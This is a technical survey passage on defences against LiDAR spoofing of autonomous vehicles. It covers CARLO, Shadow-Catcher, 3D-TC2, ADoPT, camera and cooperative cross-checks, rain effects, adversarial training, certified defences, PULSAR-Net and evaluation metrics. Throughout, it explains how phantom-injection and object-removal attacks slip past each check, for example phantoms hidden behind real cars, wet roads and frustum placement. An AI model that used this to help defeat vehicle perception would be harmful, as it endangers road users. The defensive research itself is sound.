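1. It draws lines from the sensor past the outer corners of the box and uses l to find where the shadow should end. It then examines the space from the ground up to 20 cm, which leaves out branches and signs.
2. It gives each point in this space a weight between a small minimum and 1. Points near the object and the centre of the shadow count most, while those near the edges count least because they often come from errors in the box. If the average weight, rescaled from 0 to 1, exceeds 0.2, it treats the shadow as abnormal.
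3. It groups the points in an abnormal shadow into clusters. A classifier uses the number of clusters and their density to decide whether the object is a phantom or an attacker has added points to a real object's shadow.

The third phase is necessary because the score is an average. A single point in the middle of the shadow, right behind the object, gives the maximum score of 1. An attacker could use this to make a real car look fake, so a defence against phantoms could help a removal attack. Hau and colleagues found that fooling the classifier as well would take at least 200 points.

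Hau and colleagues tested Shadow-Catcher on 600 modified KITTI scans, with fake cars, pedestrians and cyclists 5 to 8 m ahead. The detection rate was 94%. The second phase also flagged 6.9% of genuine objects, although the third phase can correct some of these mistakes. The test was fairly generous because they used the labelled boxes instead of a detector's, and chose the 20 cm height and the 0.2 threshold on the same scans they scored.

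They also assumed an attacker with at most 200 points, which set the defence's range at about 10 m. Beyond that distance, a 2 by 2 m patch of road has too few points for the check to work reliably, since the attacker can replace most or all of them. Between 5 and 10 m, the same patch has about 860 points. An attacker who can inject over 6,000 could replace them all and still have enough left to fake a whole car.

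### When the road returns nothing

Shadow-Catcher relies on unobstructed road producing ground returns. If the scan already lacks returns from the road behind a phantom, the phantom appears to have a proper shadow. Hau and colleagues found that this explained most of the phantoms their defence missed.

CARLO's penetration test has the same weakness. Rays that pass through a phantom and produce no return add nothing to N_behind. If 60 rays hit the phantom and the other 1,940 return nothing, g is zero, as it would be for a perfectly solid car.

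A test should report the detection rate separately for places with many ground returns and places with few, because otherwise the result depends on where the tester put the phantoms. Simulated roads can be especially misleading, because CARLA's default point loss leaves no large gaps in the ground returns.

### 3D-TC2: objects with no past

A convincing shadow doesn't make a spoofed object consistent with earlier scans. *Temporal Consistency Checks to Detect LiDAR Spoofing Attacks on Autonomous Vehicle Perception* (You, Hau and Demetriou, 2021) uses this in 3D-TC2, which compares what the detector reports with predictions from earlier scans.

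1. A detector draws boxes in the current scan. Meanwhile, a network called MotionNet uses the previous 20 scans to predict the contents of each cell in a top-down grid.
2. The software flattens the boxes and places them on the grid.
3. It counts the predicted classes of the cells in each box. If the detector reports a car but most of the cells are predicted to be background, the box is a suspected phantom.

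The evaluation of 3D-TC2 used 362 scans from nuScenes, each with one fake object added about 8 m ahead. 3D-TC2 caught over 98% of the fake cars that fooled the detector, whether that was PointPillars or SECOND. It caught 57% of the fake pedestrians that fooled PointPillars and 47% of those that fooled SECOND.

3D-TC2 caught 95% of the fake cyclists that fooled PointPillars, but under the rule in step 3 it would probably flag most real cyclists as fake too. In ordinary scans, MotionNet predicted a cyclist in less than 10% of the cells inside cyclist boxes.

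Each phantom appeared in only one scan, which is the easiest case for this defence. MotionNet's memory covers one second, or about 20 nuScenes scans. A phantom that lasts longer can appear in every scan in that memory, which gives it a history of its own. The phantoms in ATLAS last 3.2 seconds, so the 98% result is weak evidence of how 3D-TC2 would do against them. You et al. left attacks over several scans to future work.

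### ADoPT: clusters with no past

Defences that start from boxes inherit the detector's mistakes. Cho, Cao and colleagues (2023), in *ADoPT*, avoided this by checking the points directly:

1. Estimate how every point moved between each pair of neighbouring scans.
2. Use these movements to shift the points of the last ten scans to where they should be now, and combine them into one dense prediction.
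3. Merge the prediction with the new scan and group nearby points into clusters.
4. Discard every cluster that contains a predicted point. Any remaining cluster consists entirely of new points and may be a phantom.

False points can disrupt the first step, because the software may match a real car's old points to a phantom that has appeared beside it. ADoPT limits this by choosing the movements that minimise

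L = L_chamfer + 2 · L_coherence

L_chamfer is small when the shifted points lie close to the points of the next scan. L_coherence is small when all the points of a cluster move together, so a phantom can't easily pull away part of a real car.

Cho and colleagues tested ADoPT on modified nuScenes recordings. It detected 97% of phantom cars, 98% of phantom cyclists and 95% of phantom pedestrians when the phantoms were dense (up to 200 points), with false alarms in 4.5% of clean scans. It detected 85% of sparse phantom cars (up to 64 points), with false alarms in 9.3% of clean scans.

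These figures come from two settings, each tuned to one kind of phantom. For dense phantoms, a cluster needed at least 17 points, with neighbours no more than 0.25 apart. For sparse ones, it needed 9 points with a limit of 0.75. The kind of phantom isn't known in advance, so a vehicle might run both settings. If the two false-alarm rates held on the same roads, between 9.3% and 13.8% of clean scans would raise an alarm, which is about one false alarm per second at ten scans per second.

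ADoPT was also slow, taking 2.1 seconds to process a scan. A vehicle at 60 km/h travels 35 m in that time. A faster version took 0.7 seconds but kept only about 87% of the accuracy.

ADoPT misses phantoms that touch a real object, because the two form one cluster. As with 3D-TC2, the tests covered only phantoms that appear in a single scan. The paper suggests handling longer attacks by deleting the false points from each scan before it enters the history. This works only if ADoPT catches the phantom immediately, because any false points it misses become part of the next prediction and make the phantom look genuine.

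### A later test of CARLO and 3D-TC2

Cho and colleagues also ran the two older defences on nuScenes. The table shows the share of scans in which each defence raised an alarm. All alarms in the clean rows are false alarms.

| Scans | CARLO with PointPillars | 3D-TC2 with PointPillars | 3D-TC2 with SECOND | ADoPT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean, dense test | 47.2% | 20.7% | 19.6% | 4.5% |
| Dense fake car | 48.0% | 98.6% | 98.3% | 97.2% |
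| Dense fake cyclist | 49.4% | 95.0% | 45.8% | 98.3% |
| Dense fake pedestrian | 48.0% | 56.9% | 47.5% | 95.2% |
| Clean, sparse test | 47.9% | 16.6% | 16.3% | 9.3% |
| Sparse fake car | 54.4% | 53.5% | 84.2% | 85.4% |

CARLO raised an alarm in about half the scans whether or not they contained a phantom, so an alarm gave almost no indication that a phantom was present. Two of CARLO's developers, Cao and Mao, also worked on ADoPT, so a misunderstanding of the method is unlikely to explain this result.

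Part of the gap between this result and CARLO's original one comes from the scoring. Cho and colleagues counted scans, so one wrongly rejected box made a whole scan count as a false alarm. If CARLO wrongly rejected 2% of genuine boxes, and the errors were independent, a scan with 30 boxes would raise a false alarm 45% of the time. The sensors also differed, with 32 lasers in nuScenes and 64 in KITTI, so anyone moving CARLO to a new sensor should re-estimate its thresholds.

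The scoring doesn't explain CARLO's low detection rate, since even the sparse phantoms it was designed to detect raised an alarm only 54% of the time. ADoPT's lead is probably somewhat overstated because the group chose ADoPT's settings on this data. Bouferroum and colleagues later found that both CARLO and ADoPT fail on mirror phantoms.

### Cross-checks with a camera

A laser phantom doesn't appear in a camera image, so a vehicle could reject any LiDAR object that the camera doesn't confirm. The software would project the object's 3D box into the image and look for a matching 2D box. This check has to be explicit, and the fusion detector LoGoNet doesn't have one.

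The main objection to checking LiDAR detections against a camera is the frustum attack by Hallyburton and colleagues (2022). The attacker places a phantom object in the same direction as a real car but at a different distance. The camera image shows a car in that direction, which appears to confirm the phantom. In their study, the frustum attack disrupted camera-LiDAR fusion, while ordinary spoofing did not. (The *Explainability-Aware Frustum Attack* is a removal attack, which hides real objects instead of adding phantoms.)

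A camera can reveal a badly placed phantom because nearer objects look larger and sit lower in the image. If a real car is 20 m away and the camera is 1.8 m above the road, the rear outline of a same-sized phantom at 10 m overlaps the real car's rear outline in the image with an intersection over union (IoU) of only 0.19. At 16 m the IoU is 0.59, so a check with a threshold of 0.5 would accept the phantom. The attacker can then move the phantom closer over several scans so that the car ahead seems to brake. A stricter threshold would catch smaller shifts but would also reject more real cars whose boxes are slightly wrong.

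A phantom behind the real car can also pass the other single-scan checks. The real car blocks most of the remaining rays, so few points appear behind the phantom and CARLO's g stays low. The phantom is also in the real car's shadow, where a lack of ground points passes Shadow-Catcher's check.

Checking LiDAR against a camera can reveal removal attacks, since the camera still detects the hidden car. But the vehicle also needs a rule for when the two sensors disagree. If it brakes for anything either sensor reports, a phantom in one is enough to stop it, while if it brakes only when both agree, an attacker can hide a car by removing it from one. An attacker might also target both sensors together.

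### Scans shared by nearby vehicles

A second vehicle scans the same street from another position, and an attacker's laser may not reach its sensor. Zhang, Li and colleagues proposed a defence based on this second view in *Cooperative Perception for Safe Control of Autonomous Vehicles under LiDAR Spoofing Attacks* (2023). A different group produced ATLAS.

Each vehicle works out which areas of the ground are occupied or hidden from it, using the same shadow geometry as Shadow-Catcher. The software then follows a decision tree:

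1. Take an object that the first vehicle has detected. If any of its points fall outside the area that the second vehicle considers occupied, the object is a phantom. Otherwise it is real.
2. Remove the points of all detected objects and look for any obstacle points that are left over.
3. If some of these fall outside the second vehicle's occupied area, the first vehicle is under a removal attack. If they all fall inside it, the cause is either a removal attack that the second vehicle can't see fully or an adversarial object.
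4. Treat the places that both vehicles consider occupied as unsafe, and steer around them.

The group tested this in CARLA with two vehicles 20 m apart. They tried a phantom 8 m ahead of the first vehicle, two removal attacks on a pedestrian 12 m ahead, and a scene without an attack. The software identified all four correctly. These demonstrations were fully simulated, and four cases are too few to estimate a detection or false-alarm rate.

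The method assumes that a removal attack leaves false points between the sensor and the hidden object, but some attacks leave none. The minimum-distance attack by Cao and colleagues causes every point on a ray to be deleted, and A-HFR can remove nearly all of a target's points. With no points left over in step 2, the software reports no obstacle. Step 4 doesn't help, because the first vehicle no longer marks the place as occupied. Treating a place as unsafe when either vehicle marks it as occupied would fix this, but would also make the system accept phantoms again.

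Zhang and colleagues also assume that the attacker spoofs only one LiDAR and that the vehicles' views overlap. The vehicles need to know their relative positions and headings precisely, since a heading error of 1 degree moves a point 20 m away by 35 cm. They also have to trust each other's data. To see what happens when some of that data is false, a tester could use the framework by Anagnostopoulos and colleagues, which simulates messages from vehicles that don't exist.

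### Rain and wet roads

Capraru, Lupu and colleagues (2026), in *Leveraging Adverse Weather for Enhanced LiDAR Spoofing in Autonomous Driving*, describe how rain changes what attackers and defences can do. They call this a rain-aware threat model. Rain weakens the echo from an object at distance z according to

P = (ρ / z²) · e^(−2aR^b·z)

where ρ is the object's reflectivity, R is the rain rate in millimetres per hour, a is 0.01 and b is 0.6. At 20 m, rain of 5 mm per hour leaves 35% of the power that the sensor would receive in dry air, and rain of 30 mm per hour leaves about 5%.

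Water on the road weakens the defences even more. A thin film acts like a mirror and reflects the laser light away from the sensor. Capraru and colleagues report that in heavy rain the number of ground points beyond 12 m falls by more than 90%. In the earlier example of a 10 m shadow, a 90% loss would reduce the 650 ground points to 65 without any attack.

The group found that CARLO and Shadow-Catcher fail on wet roads from about 10 m onwards, however hard it is raining. For phantoms of up to 20 points, CARLO's g was usually zero and very rarely reached 0.05. Real cars can have values up to about 0.7 or 0.9, so these phantoms looked more solid than many real cars. Shadow-Catcher accepted phantoms as genuine because the wet road looked like their shadow. Some of this evidence comes from the group's own study, which was still under review.

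Rain is a difficulty for 3D-TC2 and ADoPT because it also changes how real objects appear in scans. A car 13 m away had about 100 points in rain of 10 mm per hour and 50 at 40 mm per hour, and rain can intensify from 2 to 12 mm per hour in under 30 seconds. The defences would then raise false alarms if the thresholds were strict and miss phantoms if the thresholds were loose. This prediction is reasonable given the point counts, but the group reports no detection or false-alarm rates for either defence in rain.

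They also simulated an attack called Rain-Reaper, which searches for the best positions for a few false points, and tested it on PointPillars. Between 10 and 20 m, the attack needed 20 points both in clear weather and at every level of rain, so the simulation doesn't show that falling rain makes phantoms easier to create at these distances. Each success rate covers only five distances. They did not use the simulator to test the defences because it doesn't model wet roads.

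Rain also limits the attacker by shortening the range at which their equipment can pick up the LiDAR's pulses. The group expects fog, snow and dust to weaken the defences in similar ways but has not measured this.

Tests of these defences should include recordings from wet roads. If none are available, deleting 90% of the ground points beyond 12 m from both clean and attacked scans would give a first idea of the effect.

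### Why these checks miss removed objects

CARLO, Shadow-Catcher and 3D-TC2 examine the detector's bounding boxes. After a successful removal attack, the hidden car has no box, so these defences have nothing to examine. A test that scores them only on boxes therefore does not measure whether they catch removal attacks.

ADoPT doesn't need bounding boxes, but its last step can detect only objects that appear, because it looks for clusters made entirely of new points. A car that has vanished leaves a cluster made entirely of predicted points, which ADoPT discards. Flagging these clusters would reveal the missing car, but it would also raise an alarm whenever a real car turned a corner or passed behind a van. Cho and colleagues left removal attacks to future work.

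Comparing a scan with earlier ones doesn't help if the object was never visible in them. You et al. expect 3D-TC2 to detect an object that disappears abruptly, but not one that stays hidden as the vehicle approaches. Sato et al. could aim their removal attack at a vehicle 110 m away. At that distance, a sensor that records 277 points from the rear of a car at 20 m records only about 9, so earlier scans may not show a car whose disappearance could be detected.

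A shadow can be better evidence of a hidden car, because deleting the car's points doesn't restore the road behind it. The rays that would have hit the road still hit the car. A hidden car 1.5 m high and 10 m away therefore leaves a 50 m gap in the ground points with no visible cause. Hau and two colleagues used this idea in a 2022 defence that searches for shadows without objects.

Wet roads also undermine this check, because scans of them contain many gaps that no object caused. Capraru and colleagues report that about 10 false points placed in such a gap can make the defence flag a hidden object, which gives the attacker a new way to create a phantom.

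## Defences that retrain the detector or repair the signal

Other defences act earlier than the physical checks. They retrain the detector so that attacks affect it less, clean the point cloud before detection, or look for the true echo in the sensor's raw signal.

### Adversarial training

Adversarial training repeats two steps:

1. Find a small change to a training scan that makes the current detector perform badly.
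2. Adjust the detector so that it finds the correct boxes in the changed scan.

The detector is different after every round, so the software has to search for a new harmful change each time. Training therefore looks for the detector settings θ that solve

min_θ max_δ L(θ, X + δ)

where X is the scan, δ is a change within some limit and L is the detection error.

Zhang, Hou and Yuan tried this on eight detectors with KITTI data. To save time, they trained with a one-step attack that moved points by up to 5 cm, while the test attack moved them by up to 10 cm. They also trained separate versions on scans with 2% of the points deleted and on scans with 164 added points. The table gives mAP averaged over the eight detectors.

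| Attack used in training and testing | Clean scans, ordinary training | Clean scans, adversarial training | Attacked scans, ordinary training | Attacked scans, adversarial training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Points moved | 72.1 | 70.2 | 34.5 | 63.3 |
| Points deleted | 72.1 | 72.7 | 45.0 | 51.2 |
| Points added | 72.1 | 62.9 | 61.4 | 60.3 |

The poor result for added points comes from two point-wise detectors, 3DSSD and PointRCNN. Training on added points roughly halved their mAP on clean scans (from 72.6 to 36.9 for PointRCNN) and made them worse under attack. The other six detectors gained an average of 6.8 mAP points under attack.

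The large gain for moved points is partly suspect because, after training, three detectors scored higher on attacked scans than on clean ones. SECOND, for example, had an mAP of 85.0 under attack but 65.6 without it. This may be because the attack software uses the true boxes to decide how to move the points, so the movements contain clues to where the boxes are. A detector can learn to use those clues during training, but a real attacker would have no reason to supply them.

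To reduce the loss of accuracy on clean scans, the group introduced balanced adversarial focal training (BAFT), which trains the detector on both clean and changed scans and gives more weight to whichever has the larger error. If the error is 1 on the clean scans and 2 on the changed ones, the changed scans get about 70% of the weight. Against attacks that move points, BAFT raised the average clean mAP to 72.4, slightly higher than with ordinary training, and the detectors still averaged 61.7 under attack.

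A laser can't reproduce most of these attacks, and the study did not test the retrained detectors on an inserted phantom car or a cleared sector. A tester could run the same loop with attacks that a laser can carry out. The detector would train on real cars that have lost most of their points to counter removal, and on phantoms labelled as empty road to counter injection. Training on phantoms this way is the opposite of ground-truth sampling, which rewards a detector for finding pasted cars.

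Retraining cannot protect a single-scan detector from every phantom. If a phantom has as many points as a real car and a proper shadow behind it, the two look the same in a single scan, so training the detector to reject the phantom would also make it reject real cars.

### Changing or filtering the scan before detection

A defence that takes less computation is to alter each scan slightly before detection to try to disrupt the attacker's pattern. Zhang, Hou and Yuan tried flipping, scaling and rotating the scan, rounding coordinates to the nearest centimetre, adding 1 cm of random noise, keeping a random 95% of the points, and deleting outliers.

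None of the seven changes that the group tested against an adaptive attacker, who calculates the attack on the changed scan, gave much protection. Rotation worked best against moved points when the attacker didn't know about the defence. Rotating the scan by 22.5 degrees raised the share of its clean mAP that PointPillars kept from 7% to 60%, but this fell to 8% when the group calculated the attack on the rotated scan. Against deleted points, the defences barely weakened the attack even when the attacker didn't know about them, since rotating or filtering a scan can't replace missing points.

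Statistical outlier removal (SOR), a common filter, measures the average distance d from each point to its nearest neighbours. It deletes the point if

d > μ + α·σ

where μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of d over the whole point cloud, and α sets how strict the filter is. This suits an object whose points are evenly spaced, but the spacing in a road scan grows with distance. With rays 0.2 degrees apart, neighbouring points on a surface facing the sensor are 3.5 cm apart at 10 m and 21 cm apart at 60 m. A single threshold can therefore delete distant cars while leaving a dense phantom nearby untouched.

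Some defences also rebuild the object. DUP-Net removes outliers and then uses a neural network to add points where the surface seems incomplete. IF-Defense fits a continuous surface with a network trained on clean objects, so its output tends to look like a normal object. On a road, a network that fills in incomplete cars could help the attacker by making a sparse phantom more convincing.

### The ICCV 2023 benchmark

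Ji, Wang and colleagues compared these methods in *Benchmarking and Analyzing Robust Point Cloud Recognition*, presented at the 2023 International Conference on Computer Vision (ICCV). They combined SOR with the surface network from IF-Defense and "hybrid training", adversarial training on a mixture of added, deleted and moved points. This combination averaged 83.45% accuracy across eight classifiers and eleven attacks, compared with 67.06% without a defence.

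| Defence | Average accuracy under attack |
|---|---|
| None | 67.06% |
| SOR | 75.19% |
| IF-Defense | 78.4% |
| Hybrid training | 79.35% |
| All three combined | 83.45% |

The strongest attack cut the accuracy of the undefended classifiers to between 10% and 34%, while the combined defence kept it between 70% and 77%. The ranking of the separate parts is less certain because nine of the published scores for hybrid training match those for IF-Defense to two decimal places, which suggests that someone copied figures between rows.

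The test objects came from ModelNet40, a collection of 12,311 computer-aided design models in 40 classes. Ji and colleagues sampled 1,024 points evenly from the surface of each object, including sides that a LiDAR would not capture. Each object appeared alone, without a road or background, and the classifier only had to identify its class.

The 83.45% figure measures how accurately design models were classified under non-adaptive attacks, since the attackers in the benchmark didn't know which defence they faced. It is little evidence of how many phantoms or hidden cars the same defence would catch in a road scan, where a detector first has to decide whether there is an object at all. Classification accuracy can't measure an injection attack, because a phantom has no correct class.

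### Certified defences

A certified defence comes with a proof that no attack below a certain size can change its answer. In *PointGuard* (Liu, Jia and Gong, 2021), the proof relies on random samples:

1. Draw many small random samples from the object's point cloud.
2. Ask a classifier to name the object from each sample.
3. Choose the class with the most votes.

If the attacker controls only a few points, most samples contain none of them. For a cloud of n points, of which the attacker controls r, the share of k-point samples with no attacker point is

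s = C(n − r, k) / C(n, k) ≈ (1 − r/n)^k

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k points from n. If each sample takes 16 of 1,000 points, s is about 85% when the attacker controls 10 points and about 37% when the attacker controls 60.

At worst, each affected sample takes a vote from the winning class and gives it to the runner-up, which narrows the lead by two votes. When the attacker changes existing points, the answer is therefore certain to stay the same if

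1 − s < (p₁ − p₂) / 2

where p₁ and p₂ are the vote shares of the winner and runner-up before the attack. Suppose 90% of the samples say "car" and 5% say "truck". The right-hand side is 0.425, so the guarantee covers 10 changed points (1 − s = 0.15) but not 60 (0.63). The limit in this example is 33 points.

Even if every sample gave the same answer, the guarantee would cover only 42 changed points or, by a similar formula, 43 added ones. Within that limit, it holds wherever the attacker puts the points. The original answer may still be wrong, and the guarantee itself has a small chance of error because the software estimates the vote shares from a finite number of samples.

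Liu and colleagues measured certified accuracy, the share of test objects that the defence classifies correctly and is guaranteed to keep classifying correctly under any attack of a given size. On ModelNet40 objects with 2,048 points, PointGuard's certified accuracy was 69.7% against 30 changed points. An actual attack of that size reduced the accuracy of an undefended classifier of the same type to zero.

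Smaller samples are less likely to contain an attacker's point, but they also make objects harder to recognise. *EPiC* (2023), a study of another voting method, repeated the training for 16-point samples and reached 80.5% accuracy without an attack. The paper describes this loss of accuracy as high.

Zhang, Jia and colleagues (2023), in *PointCert*, replaced the random samples with fixed groups. A hash function, which turns a point's coordinates into a number, assigns each point to one of 400 groups. The classifier names the object from each group, and the majority wins. An added or deleted point can affect only one group, and a moved point at most two. Ignoring ties, the number of points that the guarantee covers is

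t = ⌊(M₁ − M₂) / 2τ⌋

where M₁ and M₂ are the votes for the winner and runner-up, and τ is 1 for added or deleted points and 2 for moved ones. With 300 votes for "car" and 60 for "truck", the guarantee covers 120 added points or 60 moved ones. There is no sampling error because the groups are fixed. On ModelNet40 objects with 10,000 points, PointCert's certified accuracy was 79% against up to 50 changed points, while PointGuard's was zero in the same test.

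Measured laser attacks inject many more points than these limits allow. Sixty points were enough to fool Apollo, about 113 got past the XT32's pulse fingerprinting, and Sato and colleagues injected about 6,500 into a VLP-16. With 400 groups, PointCert can't certify a prediction against more than 200 added points, even if every group votes for the same class.

Real objects also have far fewer points than the test objects. If PointCert divided the 277 points on the rear of a car 20 m away among 400 groups, about half the groups would be empty and most of the rest would hold one or two points. Both methods also rely on another step to separate the object from the scene first. They protect the correct label of a real object, but if an attacker creates the whole object, every sample contains only the attacker's points.

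### Why a jammed point cloud can't be repaired

In *Neural Reconstruction of LiDAR Point Clouds under Jamming Attacks via Full-Waveform Representation*, Yoshida, Sato and colleagues (2026) call high-frequency removal (HFR) and its adaptive version (A-HFR) jamming attacks because they flood the receiver with pulses. When the strongest peak in the light received for a ray is an attack pulse, as it usually is under jamming, the true distance never reaches the point cloud.

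The group tried two outlier filters on jammed scans. In the attacked area, almost no point had a neighbour within 5 cm. The filters removed some of the noise but recovered no objects.

The true echo may still be in the full waveform, the record of how much light arrived at each moment while the sensor was recording. In this study, each waveform has 800 one-nanosecond steps, each representing 15 cm of distance. The waveforms for one scan with 32 lasers and 1,800 horizontal positions contain about 46 million values, compared with at most 57,600 reported distances. Most sensors discard the waveform once they have found the peak.

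Many newer LiDARs also fire several lasers at once, which makes it easier to tell the true echo from the attack pulses. An attacker's beam is wider than the sensor, so it produces the same pulses in every receiver, while the arrival time of a true echo depends on the distance to whatever that laser hit. If one laser hits a car at 20 m and another hits a wall at 35 m, their echoes arrive after 133 and 233 nanoseconds, but an attack pulse that arrives after 150 nanoseconds appears in both waveforms.

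The simplest way to use this is to average the waveforms and subtract the average from each one. In simulated tests on nuScenes with five lasers firing together, this method put only 38% of the points in the attacked area within 0.5 m of their true distance. Some attack pulses remained, and the subtraction weakened the true echoes. A wall facing the sensor is also a problem, because neighbouring lasers then receive true echoes at almost the same time.

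### How PULSAR-Net works and learns

PULSAR-Net is a neural network that labels each part of the waveform as background, a true echo or an attack pulse. The software then deletes the attack pulses and calculates the distance from the strongest remaining peak. The network compares waveforms across horizontal angle, vertical angle and time. Removing the parts that make these long-range comparisons reduced the share of recovered points from 86% to 68% and the mAP of PointPillars from 63.3 to 25.0.

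Public driving datasets contain points but not waveforms, so the group built the training data from clean scans in nuScenes and KITTI:

1. For each ray, place a smooth pulse at the time that matches the recorded distance, with a height based on the recorded brightness.
2. Treat neighbouring rays as lasers that fired together.
3. Add an attack pulse about every 100 nanoseconds, with random heights and timing errors of up to 20 nanoseconds. Use the same attack pulses for all rays that fired together.
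4. Add sensor noise.

The result for each ray is

attacked waveform = true echo + attack pulses + noise

and the software knows which parts belong to the attack. From each dataset, Yoshida and colleagues made 1,000 training scenes and 100 test scenes, with the attack covering the 90 degrees in front of the vehicle.

They consider this simulated attack stronger than HFR and A-HFR. That may not be true of A-HFR, which fires more than 25 times as often as HFR and could therefore exceed the simulated rate of ten million pulses per second. The simulation also adds the signals without limit, so the true echo always remains. A real receiver can saturate under strong light and lose the echo completely, so a tester should vary the attack's strength as well as its timing.

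The table shows mAP on the simulated nuScenes attacks for different numbers of lasers firing together.

| Condition | Points recovered | PointPillars | CenterPoint |
|---|---|---|---|
| No attack | – | 69.9 | 72.7 |
| Attack, no defence | about 3% | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| PULSAR-Net, 1 laser | 68% | 0.9 | 0.2 |
| PULSAR-Net, 5 lasers | 86% | 63.3 | 58.7 |
| PULSAR-Net, 110 lasers | 86% | 65.5 | 59.0 |

With one laser at a time, PULSAR-Net recovered two thirds of the points, but the detectors still found almost no objects. The share of recovered points is therefore a poor substitute for running a detector on the repaired scan.

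The training data also mattered. A network trained on nuScenes recovered 82% of the points in the KITTI test, but one trained on KITTI recovered only 59% in the nuScenes test.

### The test on a real sensor

The group worked with a major LiDAR manufacturer to build a sensor that outputs its full waveforms. It fires 96 lasers at once and has a ray every 0.47 degrees, horizontally and vertically, across a field of view of about 90 by 26 degrees. At that spacing, the rear of a car would return about 100 points at 20 m and 12 at 59 m.

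The researchers attacked this sensor with HFR from various positions and angles. They used the network trained on simulated nuScenes attacks and did not adapt it to the new recordings. The recordings contain 700 scans, 100 from each sequence, and people labelled 3,106 vehicles in them at distances of 3.4 to 59 m. The paper's text mentions eight sequences, but the scan count and results match seven. The sensor was stationary in four of these and was driven at up to 30.5 km/h in the other three. The table gives mAP.

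| Detector | Stationary, no attack | Stationary, attack | Stationary, attack with PULSAR-Net | Driving, attack | Driving, attack with PULSAR-Net |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PointPillars | 49.7 | 0.1 | 49.8 | 0.7 | 50.7 |
| CenterPoint | 67.1 | 0.0 | 69.4 | 0.2 | 63.1 |
| PV-RCNN | 44.0 | 0.0 | 49.8 | 0.0 | 53.8 |

With CenterPoint and a matching threshold of 0.4 IoU, PULSAR-Net recovered 91.7% of the vehicles that the attack had hidden in the stationary scenes and 73.2% in the driving scenes. This is strong evidence that a network trained only on simulated attacks can work against a real laser. But there were only seven sequences, so many of the 3,106 labels must be of the same few vehicles.

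In the stationary scenes, all three detectors scored slightly higher under attack with PULSAR-Net than they did without an attack. Yoshida and colleagues suggest that the waveform contains useful information that the normal point cloud lacks. With only four scenes, the difference could also be due to chance.

The driving results have no unattacked baseline, because the group could not reliably repeat the same drives without the laser, so it is unclear how many of the missed vehicles the detector would have missed anyway. The group also did not analyse how often the repair created false objects during the drives. False detections lower mAP, but mAP does not measure how often they would make a vehicle brake.

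### Hardware and remaining risks

PULSAR-Net needs full waveforms from a sensor that fires several lasers together, so it cannot use the VLP-16, which fires one at a time. Yoshida and colleagues list commercial sensors that fire 8, 16 or 32 lasers together, but manufacturers would still have to make the waveforms available. The network processed about 32 scans per second on an RTX 5090, a high-end graphics card, which is fast enough for a LiDAR that makes 10 or 20 scans per second.

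The group suggests running PULSAR-Net only after a separate system has detected jamming. They cite a detection rate of at least 90% for such a system at cruising speed. If the two systems fail independently, together they would recover about 66% of hidden vehicles (0.90 × 0.73) while the car is moving. A tester should therefore score the whole system, including on scans that falsely trigger the jamming alarm.

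An adaptive attacker would try to send different pulses to receivers that are active at the same time. The group considers this impractical because it would mean aiming several beams, each no more than 1 mm wide, at a moving sensor from up to 100 m away. They did not test this attack, and they did not test A-HFR on the real sensor. PULSAR-Net was also trained only to remove jamming pulses, so its results don't show whether it would work against a synchronised attack that injects a phantom car.

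## Measuring how well a defence works

Testers can measure a defence's effect on returns, flagged objects, the detector's output or the vehicle's behaviour, and a good score on one of these is weak evidence about the others. For example, a defence might delete nearly every false point in a scan and still leave enough to make the vehicle brake, while another might leave hundreds where they don't affect the driving.

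### What to measure at each level

| Level | Injection attack | Removal attack | Possible blind spot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Returns | Share of false returns removed; genuine returns removed by mistake | Share of hidden returns restored near their true distance | The remaining false points may still form an obstacle |
| Objects flagged | Share of phantoms flagged; false alarms per hour | Share of hidden objects flagged | Many flagged phantoms may be ones the detector would have ignored |
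| Detections | Share of phantoms the detector still reports | Share of hidden objects the detector still misses | The vehicle may brake for an obstacle without a class label |
| Vehicle behaviour | Needless stops, lowest speed, crashes from behind | Collisions, smallest gap | A few runs can't reveal rare failures |

The share of genuine returns that a defence keeps is nearly always close to 100%, because most of a scan is far from the attack. On recordings of real mirrors, the defence by Bouferroum and colleagues wrongly removed 483 of 22.9 million returns, or 0.002%. In the small region behind the mirrors, it wrongly removed 48 of 33,906, or 0.14%. That is about 67 times the overall rate, so a tester should report both figures.

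Papers often summarise a score's performance across all possible thresholds with the area under the ROC curve (AUC). This is the chance that a randomly chosen false return gets a higher score than a randomly chosen genuine one, so 0.5 is guesswork and 1 is perfect. On the mirror recordings, a simple score for how dark each return was had an AUC of 0.875, but at the threshold that wrongly flagged 5% of genuine returns, it found only 59% of the phantom's returns. A scan contained about 105,000 returns, so this threshold produced about 5,000 false alarms per scan.

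When a tester counts the objects a defence flags, only the phantoms that fool the detector matter. Suppose an attacker injects 100 phantoms, the detector accepts 30 and the defence flags 90. If the ten it misses are all among the 30, the defence has a detection rate of 90% but lets through a third of the phantoms that fooled the detector. This is a realistic worry because a phantom convincing enough to fool the detector may also fool the defence.

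Counting only boxes labelled "car" can also understate the danger. CenterPoint labelled the mirror phantom a car in 13 of 216 scans, but the Autoware driving software stops for any obstacle in its path. In the recordings with the largest mirror, a tracked phantom overlapped the vehicle's path in 41 of 85 scans.

Testers who measure vehicle behaviour should define a failure before running the test. In Bouferroum and colleagues' closed-loop runs, the phantom stopped the undefended vehicle every time, but always for less than two seconds. Counting only stops of two seconds or more would have given the attack a success rate of zero. Yet in all five runs with a second car following, that car hit the vehicle from behind.

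### How average precision hides an attack

Average precision (AP) may fall only slightly even when many attacks succeed, because it covers every object in a dataset, while an attacker usually needs to add or hide only one. Suppose a detector processes 1,000 scans with 20 cars each. It finds 18,000 of the 20,000 cars and draws 2,000 wrong boxes, so its precision and recall are both 0.90. An attacker then puts a phantom in half of the scans, and the detector accepts half of the phantoms. The 250 extra boxes lower precision to 18,000 / 20,250 = 0.89. If the attacker instead tries to hide 500 of the detected cars and succeeds with half, recall falls to 17,750 / 20,000 = 0.89.

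Low-confidence phantoms affect AP even less, because a wrong box lowers precision only at confidence thresholds low enough to include it. In the ATLAS benchmark, Zhang and colleagues found that 54% of the largest world-fixed phantoms fooled the detector MSF-8f, while its mAP fell from 74.4 to 74.1. Removal attacks lowered mAP more because they can also erase other objects in the same sector. Even so, when the 20-degree attack hid 99% of its targets from PTT, mAP fell only from 74.9 to 71.4.

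In tests by Sun and colleagues on KITTI, phantoms lowered PointPillars' AP for cars from 76.9 to 56.7. Much of this drop is probably due to the small number of labelled cars in KITTI scans. The 120 scans that Hau and colleagues checked by hand held 444 cars, or 3.7 per scan, so one phantom makes up a large share of the boxes in a scan. The drop in AP therefore depends on how busy the street is as well as on the attack.

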